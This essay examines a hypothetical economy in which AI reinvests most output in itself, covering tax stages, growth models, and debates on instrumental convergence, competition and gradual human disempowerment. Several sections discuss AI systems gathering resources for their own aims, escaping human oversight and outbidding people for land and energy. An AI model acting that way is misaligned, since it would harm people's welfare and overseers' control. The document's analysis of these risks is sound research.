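# AI that invests in its own growth: consequences for output, taxation and human welfare

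## What the scenario says, and the economic terms it uses

The self-investment scenario is a possible future economy in which artificial intelligence (AI) produces most of the output, and most of the proceeds go to building, running or serving AI rather than to people. AI systems in data centres design chips and direct mines and robot factories. The robots build power plants and more data centres, which run more AI. Such an economy could be enormous by the usual measures and still produce very little food, housing or medical care.

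Much of the vocabulary for discussing this scenario comes from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood of the University of Virginia. (Korinek also holds an unpaid seat on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company.) In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the economic effects of AI into two stages. In Stage 1, AI displaces workers, but humans remain the main consumers of the economy's output. In Stage 2, AI systems also absorb a growing share of that output, in data centres, power plants and supporting infrastructure, and little of this share becomes wages or human consumption. Their example is an AI company that runs itself and reinvests most of its surplus. They call Stage 2 "only a hypothetical" and use it to stress-test tax systems.

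Korinek and Lockwood's technical companion paper, *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), starts from transformative AI, which it defines as machines able to do essentially all economically valuable work. This is a demanding condition because it requires robots that can do physical jobs as well as software that can do office jobs.

There are three routes by which an economy might arrive at self-investment:

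- A few people own the AI industry, already consume nearly all they want, and reinvest the rest.
- AI systems pursue aims of their own and gather resources for them.
- Competition rewards whichever firm reinvests most, so that firms which pay out their profits shrink beside those that do not.

### One year's accounts

Suppose an economy's output in one year is 100. Output means the value of everything the economy produces in the year, without double counting. If a power company sells electricity to a data centre, the data centre sells computing time to a software firm, and the firm sells a chatbot subscription to a household, adding up all three sales would count the electricity three times. Statisticians therefore count only the subscription. They treat the electricity and the computing time as intermediate use, meaning goods and services that a business uses up in making something else.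 The same AI model can provide a final service when a household uses it as a chatbot and an intermediate service when a factory or research laboratory uses it.

AI firms therefore cannot produce a large output figure merely by selling to each other. They must also produce final output, which in a simple economy is either final consumption or investment. Final consumption is goods and services that people use for their own sake. Investment is output that lasts and helps with production in later years, such as a robot or a power plant.

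In the first version of the accounts, 80 goes to final consumption and 20 to investment. This split is close to that of a rich country today. Korinek and Lockwood put consumption in the United States at about two-thirds of income, and public services, which also serve people, make up much of the rest. In the second version, 10 goes to final consumption and 90 to investment. Output is 100 in both, so the headline figure for economic growth would not distinguish them.

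Every sale is also somebody's income, so the same 100 can be divided by who receives it. The labour share is the fraction that firms pay out as wages, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) show that wages and capital income add up to exactly the whole of output if markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output. Capital's share is now about a third, so in the 80/20 economy workers might receive 65 and owners 35. The labour share held roughly steady through the industrial age and has slipped in recent decades. Total wages can rise even when the labour share falls. If output rose from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share dropped from 65 percent to 10 percent, total wages would rise from 65 to 100.

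The scenario is mainly about how the economy uses its output, which is a separate question from how income is divided. Owners who receive 95% of income can spend it on themselves or on robots.

The owners' income can be divided further into a normal return and economic rent. Suppose that the economy's buildings, machines and computers are worth 400, and that investors will put up money only if they expect at least 6 percent a year. Leaving wear and tear aside, 24 of the owners' 35 is then the normal return, which is just large enough to make an investment worthwhile. The other 11 is economic rent, a return above the normal one. Land yields rent because its owner did nothing to create it. Korinek and Lockwood add other sources that an AI economy might make more valuable: radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, deposits of rare earths, datasets that nobody can replicate, and monopoly.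 Economists care about the distinction because a tax on rent leaves the underlying investment worth making, whereas a tax on the normal return may not.

In practice, rent is hard to distinguish from a normal return on a risky investment. A chip company that earns 40 percent a year may be collecting rent, or it may be the one survivor of ten ventures that all looked equally risky at the start. In the second case, investors needed the prospect of 40 percent to take part at all, so some or all of the apparent rent is a normal return for taking that risk.

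### Production without workers

In today's economy a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. A standard formula for this, which Korinek and Lockwood use as their baseline, is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is a measure of productivity, and α is capital's share of income. With α at one third, an economy that doubles its capital and keeps the same workforce gets only about 26 percent more output. Trammell and Korinek also treat the harsher case in which machines are poor substitutes for workers. There output approaches a ceiling that the workforce sets, however much capital the economy piles up.

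If machines do all the work, α rises to 1, labour drops out of the formula, and output becomes Y = AK. Economists call this an AK economy. Output is a constant multiple of capital, so doubling the number of robots, data centres and power plants doubles output. With capital of 400 and output of 100, A is 0.25.

Growth in such an economy depends on s, the share of output it reinvests. Next year's capital is K + sAK, so capital and output both grow at the rate s × A. That is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 percent a year, for the 80/20 economy and 22.5 percent for the 10/90 economy. If 5 percent of the capital wears out each year, the 80/20 economy spends its entire investment of 20 on replacements and does not grow, while the 10/90 economy still grows at 17.5 percent.

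AK economies have so far existed only in theory, as the Harvard Business School economist Matthew Weinzierl points out in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), his comment on an early draft of the tax paper. He also notes that Daron Acemoglu forecasts a much slower and perhaps permanently limited displacement of workers. The formula leaves out land, ores and anything else that machines need but cannot make. Korinek and Lockwood have a second version that includes such a fixed factor, and in that version doubling the machines no longer doubles output. The AK economy is best treated as a limiting case. It isolates what happens when labour stops being the bottleneck, and it almost certainly overstates how long growth could continue at a constant rate.

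### Deferred consumption and diverted resources

People who live long enough could end up far richer in an economy that puts 90 out of every 100 units of output into machines, even though they consume little at first. Suppose two populations in the AK economy just described start with the same capital and an output of 100, and nothing wears out. One consumes 80 percent of its output every year and the other 10 percent. The thrifty population initially has an eighth as much to live on, but its output grows at 22.5 percent a year, compared with 5 percent for the other. Someone in the thrifty population who died in year ten would only have lost by the arrangement. After 14 years, however, the thrifty population consumes more than the other, about 171 against 158. After 20 years, its output is about 5,800, compared with 265.

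This is deferred consumption, meaning output that an economy reinvests now and people consume later. Diverted resources are output that never reaches people, now or later. Suppose the same 90 goes into the same data centres, but people have no claim on what the centres will produce, and human consumption stays at 10 while output climbs to 5,800. After 20 years, people receive less than 0.2 percent of output.

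Most disagreement about whether the scenario would be a disaster is about whether the investment will eventually lead to consumption or only to more investment. A single year's accounts are nearly useless for deciding this, because the spending on buildings, chips and electricity is the same in both cases. The difference depends on who will control the capital later and what they will want from it. Even owners who sincerely intend to consume one day may reinvest every year, and if they never stop, nobody will receive the consumption they planned.

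Some of the 90 might not be investment. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of Stage 2, an AI entity owns all the capital and spends part of its resources each year on its own goals. This spending adds nothing to the capital stock or to human welfare, and the government cannot tax it. Ordinary national accounts have no obvious category for it. It is the clearest case of diversion, because no later decision could turn those resources back into consumption.

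Weinzierl finds the idea of Stage 2 unclear about whether humans are still in charge of the AI. If they are, he is fairly relaxed, since there would be abundance and most governments already tax capital income, but he doubts that taxation would mean much if they are not. His distinction does not quite match the one between deferral and diversion, because human owners can divert resources from everybody else by never spending them. It does suggest that diversion would be harder to undo if humans were not in charge.

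### Mass unemployment and investment booms

Two more familiar scenarios are easy to mistake for this one.

In the more common scenario, AI takes most of the jobs and the people who own it grow very rich. *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes high unemployment, at least for a time, while rising returns to capital make the rich richer. This is a grave problem of distribution, but the owners still spend their money on houses, travel and household robots, so output still ends in final consumption, even if only a few people do the consuming. This is Stage 1 in Korinek and Lockwood's terms. Firms still have human customers, and a government can tax what the owners buy and pass the money on. In the 10/90 economy, by contrast, a government that took all final consumption would collect only 10. The self-investment scenario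 normally includes the loss of most jobs, but that loss can also happen without self-investment.

The scenario also differs from an investment boom, in which companies build data centres because they expect people to pay for the results, directly or through a chain of other firms. Engineers and construction workers earn wages from the building and spend them. If the customers don't appear, investors lose money and the building stops. In the self-investment scenario, the building does not depend on a human customer at the end of the chain. Heavy spending on data centres would occur in the early years of either, so on its own it is weak evidence for the scenario.

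With round numbers chosen only for illustration, the cases look like this:

| Economy producing 100 | Final consumption | Investment and AI's own use | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 80 | 20 | 65% |
| Investment boom | 70 | 30 | 65% |
| Mass unemployment, owners consuming | 80 | 20 | near 0 |
| Self-investment | 10 | 90 | near 0 |

### Butler's machines

The scenario can easily be labelled science fiction, and the idea does have literary precedents. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He wrote that humans are "creating our own successors". His machines need people to build, feed and repair them, and people do so because they believe that their "interest lies in that direction". Butler developed the idea further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).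 *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early thinking about self-reproducing machines, explains that no machine in the novel has to copy itself, because groups of machines make other machines and the market drives the process. The same history describes how Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, imagined in about 1867 a machine that makes others like itself and might dig its own coal. In a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called his own theory "obviously absurd" and said that he had first developed it "for mere fun". It still contains a serious economic mechanism. People keep improving the machines that make machines because each improvement earns somebody money, so the process can continue even if nobody wants the end result.

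## Arguments that AI would reinvest in itself: goals, owners and competition

Butler's mechanism is an early version of the argument from competition. The arguments from AI goals and from satisfied owners came later. Each argument rests partly on conceptual premises, which readers can check by reasoning, and partly on empirical premises about how AI systems, rich people or firms will behave. The empirical premises are less certain because most of them concern an economy that nobody has yet observed.

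### AI systems with goals of their own

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a short lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) explained that this applies even to a robot built only to play chess. With more computers, the robot could play more and better games, and computers need energy, matter and space. A robot able to plan would therefore have a reason to acquire all of these, even though nobody had given it a desire for money or power.

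*The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the argument a more general form, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide audience. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if it helps with a wide range of other goals, and acquiring resources is one of his main examples. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, but they have good reason to do it because the trouble they would otherwise face would interfere with their other goals.

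Applied to the economy, the argument runs:

1. Whatever an agent wants, more energy, matter and computing power will usually help it get more of it (conceptual).
2. Advanced AI systems will have aims that they can always advance further, and will plan far enough ahead to act on them (empirical).
3. They will be able to acquire resources and keep them (empirical).
4. So AI systems will gather resources and use them for their own aims.

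Whether an AI system reinvests the resources it gathers depends on how patient it is. Suppose a system aims to calculate as many digits of pi as possible by a date fifty years away, in the AK economy described earlier, where each unit of capital yields 0.25 a year. A unit that goes into machines instead of digits grows to more than nine units in ten years, so the system would do best to build machines for decades and calculate almost nothing during that time. A system that gave most weight to this year's digits would start calculating at once. People get nothing in either case, because the patient system delays calculating only so that it can calculate more later.

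Bostrom acknowledges that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent without efficient technology for acquiring resources, and that a latecomer may find that rivals have already taken everything within reach. He also concedes that nobody fully understands how the reasoning changes when several powerful agents must take account of each other, as agents in an economy normally do.

One objection is that developers train AI systems to serve users, and such systems need not have open-ended goals. A system asked to book a flight, for example, has finished once it books the flight. Omohundro's definition of drives allows for this: they are tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and training is an attempt to counteract them. Some goals would also discourage an AI from growing. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources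 as possible.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has tested the argument with decision theory. He imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and concludes that we should not think it more likely than not that the agent would choose to acquire resources. This is a useful corrective to the claim that "almost any goal" would lead an agent to seek resources, but much depends on how one models the choice. Resources matter because they open up options later, so a model in which gathering them opens no options leaves out that value. Random desires are also a poor guide to trained systems, whose aims come from what developers reward.

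Bostrom answers the objection by arguing that a limited goal doesn't guarantee limited acquisition. An AI that must make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, check them, and then keep building equipment to check them again, since each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. This requires an unusual agent that considers a rise from 99.9999 to 99.99999 percent worth pursuing and has no better use for its resources. A system that stops once it has probably succeeded avoids the problem. Nathaniel Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to promote a goal, which the usual presentations don't supply. The paperclip example works if any increase in probability counts as promoting the goal, but it may fail on a stricter account.

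A more practical answer is that people will give AI systems open-ended aims. The instruction "Run this company and make as much profit as you can" has no finishing point, and an obedient system will pursue it harder than a disobedient one. This seems to me the better reply, though it shifts the source of the trouble from goals that AI systems happen to develop to what owners ask for and what markets reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether present systems gather resources without being asked.

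### Owners who have enough

The argument from ownership assumes instead that AI systems do exactly what their owners ask, that the owners are few, and that these people reach a point where they want little more for themselves. Income they don't spend, give away or pay in tax is saving, and in the accounts of a closed economy saving equals investment. The money will go into more machines as long as building them looks worthwhile.

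It is fairly plausible that the owners of a large AI economy would reinvest most of its output. If 10,000 owners each spent $1 billion a year on themselves, they would consume $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of what the world now produces. In an economy ten times as large as today's world economy, the same spending would be less than 1 percent of output. To keep consumption at 80 percent of output there, each owner would have to spend nearly $100 billion a year.

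Whether wants run out like this is an empirical question, and today's rich are an imperfect guide to it. Bostrom notes that people usually seek far more than they need, often for status, friends and influence, and less commonly for altruistic or other expensive projects. Three habits of the rich might therefore break the chain.

Status spending diverts output from reinvestment only if owners compete through what they consume. A contest to build the largest palace, for example, is wasteful, but it does direct output to final consumption. If owners instead compete over the size of their holdings, they win by reinvesting.

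Philanthropy helps more, but how much depends on its form. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent of their assets each year. In the AK economy, where capital yields 25 percent, a foundation that paid out 5 percent would still grow by 20 percent a year. If every owner gave everything to such foundations, people would receive a fifth of output, which could be an enormous amount in absolute terms, and the other four-fifths would be reinvested in machines.

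Inheritance divides fortunes slowly. In the 10/90 economy, capital grows about 440-fold in thirty years. An owner who then split the estate between two children would leave each of them about 220 times what the owner started with. Heirs may, however, spend more freely than their parents.

Extravagant owners have a limited effect in the long run, because they end up with a smaller share of the capital. Suppose two groups of owners start with equal capital, and one consumes 80 percent of its income while the other consumes 10 percent. Their joint consumption is initially 45 percent of their joint output. After 20 years, the thrifty group owns about 96 percent of the capital, and joint consumption has fallen to 13 percent of output. The argument therefore holds even if some owners always want to consume more, provided that others keep reinvesting, property is secure, and no tax or custom moves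 wealth back towards people who would spend it.

### Firms that outgrow their rivals

Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) applies this kind of selection to minds. It imagines some agents that spend part of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as leisure and companionship, and others that put everything into work and expansion. If nothing restrains the competition, the second group multiplies and crowds out the first. The result could be a highly productive civilisation in which nobody has a life worth living, though no one intended it. Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a single global decision-making authority that could limit the competition.

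Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, applied the idea to business in *Ascended Economy* (2016). He imagines a company in which people are replaced one role at a time. Robots replace the workers, software replaces the managers, and automated funds replace the investors. Human customers are unnecessary too if companies sell to each other. For example, a mine sells metal to a robot maker, which sells robots to the mine, and both expand. Growth models are needed to judge whether such a loop could sustain itself.

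In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how the present economy could lead to something like Alexander's loop. In his scenario, companies adopt AI management because it decides faster and costs less. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and transport find that other automated companies are their best partners, and they come to supply mainly one another. Critch calls the result a "production web". Shareholders see good profits and have little reason to intervene, and by the time people understand what the companies are doing, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. Eventually the web uses up things that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch argues that no single company is essential to this outcome, because if one holds back, a rival takes its place.

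These arguments are right that whatever grows faster makes up a rising share of the total. Their empirical claims, that paying people slows a firm's growth and that nobody can prevent the race to grow, are weaker than they look. An investor can own part of a firm that reinvests everything and still live well by selling a few shares each year. If the firm grows by 22.5 percent a year and the investor sells 5 percent of the holding each year, the holding still grows by about 16 percent a year. Competition between firms therefore doesn't stop owners from consuming. Owners would stop consuming only if their shares passed to buyers who never spend, or if managers stopped acting for the shareholders.

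People can also be outgrown without being harmed. An owner whose share of the economy falls from 10 percent to 1 percent is better off if the economy has grown a hundredfold. People are harmed if faster-growing rivals can outbid them for land and energy or take their property by force.

### How people could lose both levers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed version of the competition argument. It is about a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system seizing power. The economy chapter bears most directly on self-investment.

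Consumer spending and wages play a large part in the American economy, which gives people influence as buyers and as workers. They sometimes use this influence deliberately, in boycotts and strikes, but Kulveit and colleagues think its unnoticed effects matter more. Consumers can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas find it worth their while to supply it. Nobody has to plan this, but it depends on consumers having money, which they have mainly because they can do useful work.

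If AI does the work, people stop earning wages and lose the influence they have as workers. They also lose some of their influence as buyers, since most households' spending comes from wages. Meanwhile, firms let AI systems make more of the decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment, so human preferences affect those decisions less.

Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons why firms would move in this direction. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to faster ones. AI systems are easy to copy, whereas human experts take years to train. Firms that employ people must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay payroll taxes, and few equivalent costs apply to AI. People who expect a machine to take over a job stop training for it, which makes the machine more necessary.

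The chapter then distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today through capital ownership or public payments, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. Growth is high, but almost all activity goes into computing infrastructure and calculations that interest no human. This is close to the self-investment scenario. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and the supply chains that serve people decay for lack of demand. Food might be expensive even if entertainment were almost free.

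The argument is vulnerable where it moves from lost wages to lost buying power. Wages are not the only source of income, and if machines do all the work, the income from it goes to whoever owns the machines. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention share ownership and basic income. They need a further reason to think that people would lose control of the income. They suggest that AI activity may become too fast and complex for people to oversee and, citing Alexander, that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Both are empirical predictions, and the second depends on law as well as technology.

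### Replies from those who expect owners to keep control

In his notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to human owners, whose own AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, firms could copy them until wages barely covered the cost of running each copy. If AI wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. Davidson also sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own capital, since a person can let an AI make money without supervision and still own the proceeds.

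Davidson expects a severe concentration of power, but he doubts that the people at the top would also lose control, provided that AI does what they ask. They would be few, have truthful advisers and deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. In notes he describes as very rough, he guesses that the disempowerment of everyone despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

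Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that all humans would lose control, but much weaker against the claim that AI would reinvest in itself. The argument from ownership starts with a small group of owners who have obedient AI systems and more income than they can use. The objection changes who decides to reinvest but leaves open how much they will reinvest.

Voters could decide differently from owners, since most would have plenty of unmet wants. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. The closest existing cases are states funded by oil, and they vary a great deal. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births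 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. So a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may or may not look after them. Both governments still needed human soldiers and officials, though, and advanced AI could remove that dependence too.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that ownership protects people for long. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he pointed to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Their example shows that owning the old economy doesn't guarantee a share of the new one. But the new wealth went to other people, so the example is better evidence for a change of owners than for an economy without human owners.

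Davidson also makes the strongest case he can against his own position. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, along with hundreds of firms that adapt their products. Their systems don't seek power but spend some resources on aims of their own, and customers tolerate this because the systems are useful. People gradually come to think this is fine, or even good. Those who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected. However, it requires AI to remain slightly misaligned for a long time, and he suspects that it would not, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on fixing the problem.

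The economist Tyler Cowen rejects more of the argument. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control, and expects AI to be cheap, decentralised and largely owned by humans. He sees no real argument that AI systems would collude against people, and thinks "checks and balances forever" more likely. His point about ownership is serious, but his point about collusion does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, who say explicitly that their scenario involves no coordinated power-seeking. The harm in their scenario comes from competition, and a world of many rival AI systems has more competition.

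Cowen also rejects the whole chapter's premise. At a conference in New York in May 2026, he said that AI "will not bring mass unemployment", although it will change most jobs (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, people keep both levers and the argument does not apply. Kulveit and colleagues consider AI that can replace people in nearly all work, so the two sides may partly be forecasting different technologies.

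### An economy that already aims at growth

Kulveit and colleagues regard today's economy as fairly well aligned with what people want, and fear that AI will weaken that alignment. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, think the economy is already misaligned. They write from post-growth economics, a family of views holding that wealthy countries should aim for human wellbeing within environmental limits instead of rising output. In their view, the present economy pursues endless growth while billions of people cannot meet essential needs and humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are estimated limits on safe environmental change. They argue that developers who build advanced AI inside such an economy would be training it to pursue exponential growth.

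This provides a source for the open-ended aim, which the argument from AI goals lacked. A system that learns from profit and market share may learn to pursue more of both. Whether training works like that is an empirical question, and O'Neill and colleagues assert it more than they show it. There is also evidence against the broader diagnosis. Rich countries have pursued growth for generations and still devote most of their output to final consumption, so the pursuit of growth has not by itself produced an economy that mainly reinvests in itself. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, that is because the economy has always needed people as workers and buyers, a need that AI might remove.

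The post-growth proposals nevertheless fit the arguments quite well. O'Neill and colleagues would replace optimising with satisficing, or accepting a result that is good enough. A satisficing AI would make its 32 paperclips, check them once and stop. O'Neill and colleagues would also cap resource use, treat AI as a commons, and favour tools that extend what people can do over systems that act on their own. Caps would restrain competition only if they bound every serious competitor, because a firm or country outside them could keep expanding while the others held back. Bostrom's singleton responds to the same difficulty, but neither proposal includes an account of how rivals would agree to it.

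## Growth models: can an economy run without human customers?

In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, the technology writer Martin Ford argued that full automation would eventually send a mass-market economy into decline, because the people who buy its products depend on wages to pay for them. An essay on AI and the next economy from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes the point more generally: "demand requires broadly distributed purchasing power."

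The principle holds for firms that sell to households. A pizza chain, for example, closes if nobody can afford pizza. But final output includes investment as well as consumption, and a mining company spends money on a robot just as a family spends money on dinner. In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, the blogger cousin_it (2026) compares customers who have nothing to offer to lions, which will gladly eat a producer's food but give nothing useful in return. A producer wants a customer with something to offer, and an AI company that supplies electricity or chips is a better customer in this sense than a person with no income.

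This shows that one firm can do without human customers. Finding out whether a whole economy can requires formal models. These can show that such an economy is possible under stated assumptions, but not that anyone will build it.

### Von Neumann's expanding economy

The mathematician John von Neumann published the classic model in 1937. It lists production processes that each turn fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of other goods one period later. All output becomes the next period's input. The problem is to find the highest constant rate at which such an economy can grow. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* restates this problem in modern notation.

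People appear in von Neumann's version only as workers, whose food and other necessities are inputs to production, like fuel. If machines replace the workers, the model no longer contains any people, but its mathematics stays the same.

Suppose an economy has only two goods, robots and energy. Making one robot uses up 0.5 robots and 0.25 units of energy. Making one unit of energy uses up 0.25 robots and 0.5 units of energy. Making one of each therefore uses up 0.75 robots and 0.75 units of energy. If the economy starts with 100 robots and 100 units of energy, it can make 100 ÷ 0.75, or about 133, of each, so it grows by a third.

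The two companies can sell everything they don't use themselves. To make 133 robots, the robot company needs about 67 robots and 33 units of energy. It keeps 67 of its 100 robots and trades the other 33 to the energy company, which needs 33 robots and has 33 units of energy to spare. At a price of one robot per unit of energy, each company puts in goods worth 100 and ends the period with goods worth 133. Each earns a return on investment of one third, the same as the growth rate, without selling anything to a person.

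Growth slows if people consume part of the output. If they take a tenth of each good, 90 of each remain, which is enough to make 120 (90 ÷ 0.75), so growth falls to 20 percent. If they take a quarter, the remaining 75 are only enough to make another 100, so the economy doesn't grow.

| Share that people consume | Growth per period | Output of each good after ten periods | People's part of that output |
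|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 1,776 | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | 619 | 62 |
| 25% | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 40% | −20% | 11 | 4 |

In this economy, human customers slow growth, because whatever they consume can't be used to make more robots and energy. This is the opposite of the popular objection that an economy needs human customers to grow. Growth is fastest when people get nothing, so the growth rate is a bad measure of what the economy is worth to them.

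The result assumes, among other things, that doubling all inputs doubles output, so nothing can be in fixed supply. It also assumes that the loop is complete. A real robot needs bearings, lubricants, sensors and hundreds of other things, and each needs its own automated process. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* notes that the maximum growth rate should rise with the number of available technologies and fall as the economy has to produce more kinds of goods.

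The companies must also want to expand and always find the trades that keep everyone busy, which real firms might not do. If the robot company expected fewer orders from the energy company, it would buy less energy, and the energy company might then order fewer robots. An economy of machines could therefore have recessions, but von Neumann's model refutes the stronger claim that it could not run at all.

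### Capital that replicates itself

Von Neumann's economy is an AK economy with many goods. In both, capital produces more capital at a constant rate, and a shortage of workers never limits growth. More recently, researchers have tried to estimate that rate and determine whether it could rise.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the price of the best humanoid robots at about $100,000 and predicts that it will fall as technology improves and factories gain experience. It estimates that a robot could then earn the cost of a second robot in about six months. If owners reinvested all of these earnings, the number of robots would quadruple every year. The paper treats this growth rate as a soft lower bound, because outside investors would also put money into anything so profitable, and then only the speed of the factories would limit growth.

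Six months is a plausible doubling time for the first robots, which would sell their labour at prices still set by human wages. Once there were billions of robots, an hour of their work would sell for much less, so the estimate is a poor guide to the tenth or twentieth doubling.

Other models produce explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews three arguments for it. All three treat AI as a substitute for labour that an economy can accumulate by buying more computers, whereas it cannot buy a larger population. If some of the AI does research, each round of investment also improves the technology for the next. The review finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can do most or all tasks.

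*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches that result through a different mechanism. In its model, growing stocks of data and capital let machines take over more tasks. Accumulating either one alone produces only finite growth, but when both accumulate, each speeds up the other's growth and output becomes infinite within a finite time. No real economy can do that, so the result is best read as a sign that the model leaves out whatever would eventually limit growth.

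In *Data-Driven Automation*, households own the capital and choose how much to save, and their consumption becomes infinite along with output. Self-replicating capital can therefore make people extremely rich, as long as they own it and eventually spend the proceeds.

### What would stop the growth

Anything the economy needs but cannot make will eventually limit its growth. In the two-good example, suppose a shortage of sites for power plants holds energy production at 100 units per period. Robot production rises from 100 to 150 and then to 200, where it stops because there is no energy for more. Only 125 of those 200 robots are needed to maintain production. The other 75 cannot help make more robots or energy.

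A shortage of land or copper would limit production in the same way. Better technology can raise the limit. If making a robot took half as much energy, robot production could reach 400. These limits determine how large a machine economy could become, which might be very large. They also make people and machines compete for the same scarce inputs, which is the subject of Korinek's model of a machine-only economy.

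Tasks that resist automation can also limit growth. If every robot needed an hour of inspection by a qualified person, the number of robots produced could never exceed the number of hours inspectors worked. Restrepo (2025), in a theoretical chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, from accessory work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy in his model automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some accessory work to people. Output then becomes the sum of what computers and people each contribute, so a shortage of people no longer limits growth.

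In a sum like this, the human share can shrink to almost nothing without anyone's wage falling. Wages in Restrepo's model converge on the value of the computing resources needed to do the same work. This result depends largely on his definition of AGI, which assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. The model contains no argument against someone who doubts that AI will ever care for toddlers or repair old plumbing, but to challenge its conclusion, they would have to show that growth depends on those jobs.

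Software could also advance much faster than the physical economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that once human thinking is no longer the bottleneck, physical capital will be. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines could build factories, power lines and more machines. The paper also describes a dual economy that could emerge if AI respects human property. People would continue to work with their own capital while an increasingly self-contained AI economy grew rapidly alongside them, and the human share of the total would gradually vanish. Inequality among people might rise at first and then decline, but they would not share in most of the growth.

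Breakdowns might matter more than average growth. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), shocks damage a population of AI systems and people help restore it. People can repair only so much, so their help becomes negligible as the AI population grows. Whether growth can then continue without limit depends on how the systems do on their own in good and bad times. In an invented example, the population doubles in a normal year and loses nine-tenths of its systems in a bad one. With one bad year in five, it still grows by 60 percent every five years. With one in four, it shrinks by 20 percent every four years. An economy could therefore look self-sufficient for a long time and still need people for rare emergencies.

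*Explosive growth from AI automation* also considers two social obstacles. Governments could restrict AI, which would slow a machine economy whether or not its customers were human. People might also prefer goods and services from other people, such as live music or human teachers. That preference would seriously limit growth only while people do much of the buying, because automated firms trading robots for electricity have no reason to prefer human-made goods.

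### Models in which demand collapses

Some models nevertheless predict that automation would shrink the economy. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas looks for the conditions under which the popular objection would be right. He imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner consumes 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over the fishing and harvesting, the workers lose their income, so the island sells only 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

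In his first model, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents. Workers initially receive 60 percent of income, so the average is 62 cents. Households also spend 38 regardless of income, and output settles at 100, because 38 plus 62 percent of 100 is 100. AI then cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, which lowers the average to 23.5 cents. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have nearly all they want, so the fixed part of spending rises only to 40. Output falls to about 52.

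This model sets investment at zero, so whatever owners don't spend drops out of the economy. Imas calls this a strong assumption and relaxes it in a second version, where investment is 15 percent of output before AI arrives. To keep output at 100 after wages collapse, investment would have to rise above 50 percent. He thinks that is unrealistic unless profitable opportunities multiply, so in this version output falls to about 37.

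But the self-investment scenario describes an economy that invests more than half of its output. The disagreement is about whether there would be enough projects worth building. When people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates normally fall until firms borrow the difference. But rates cannot fall far below zero, because savers can hold cash instead. If the remaining projects aren't worth doing even at the lowest possible rate, the savings go unused and output shrinks.

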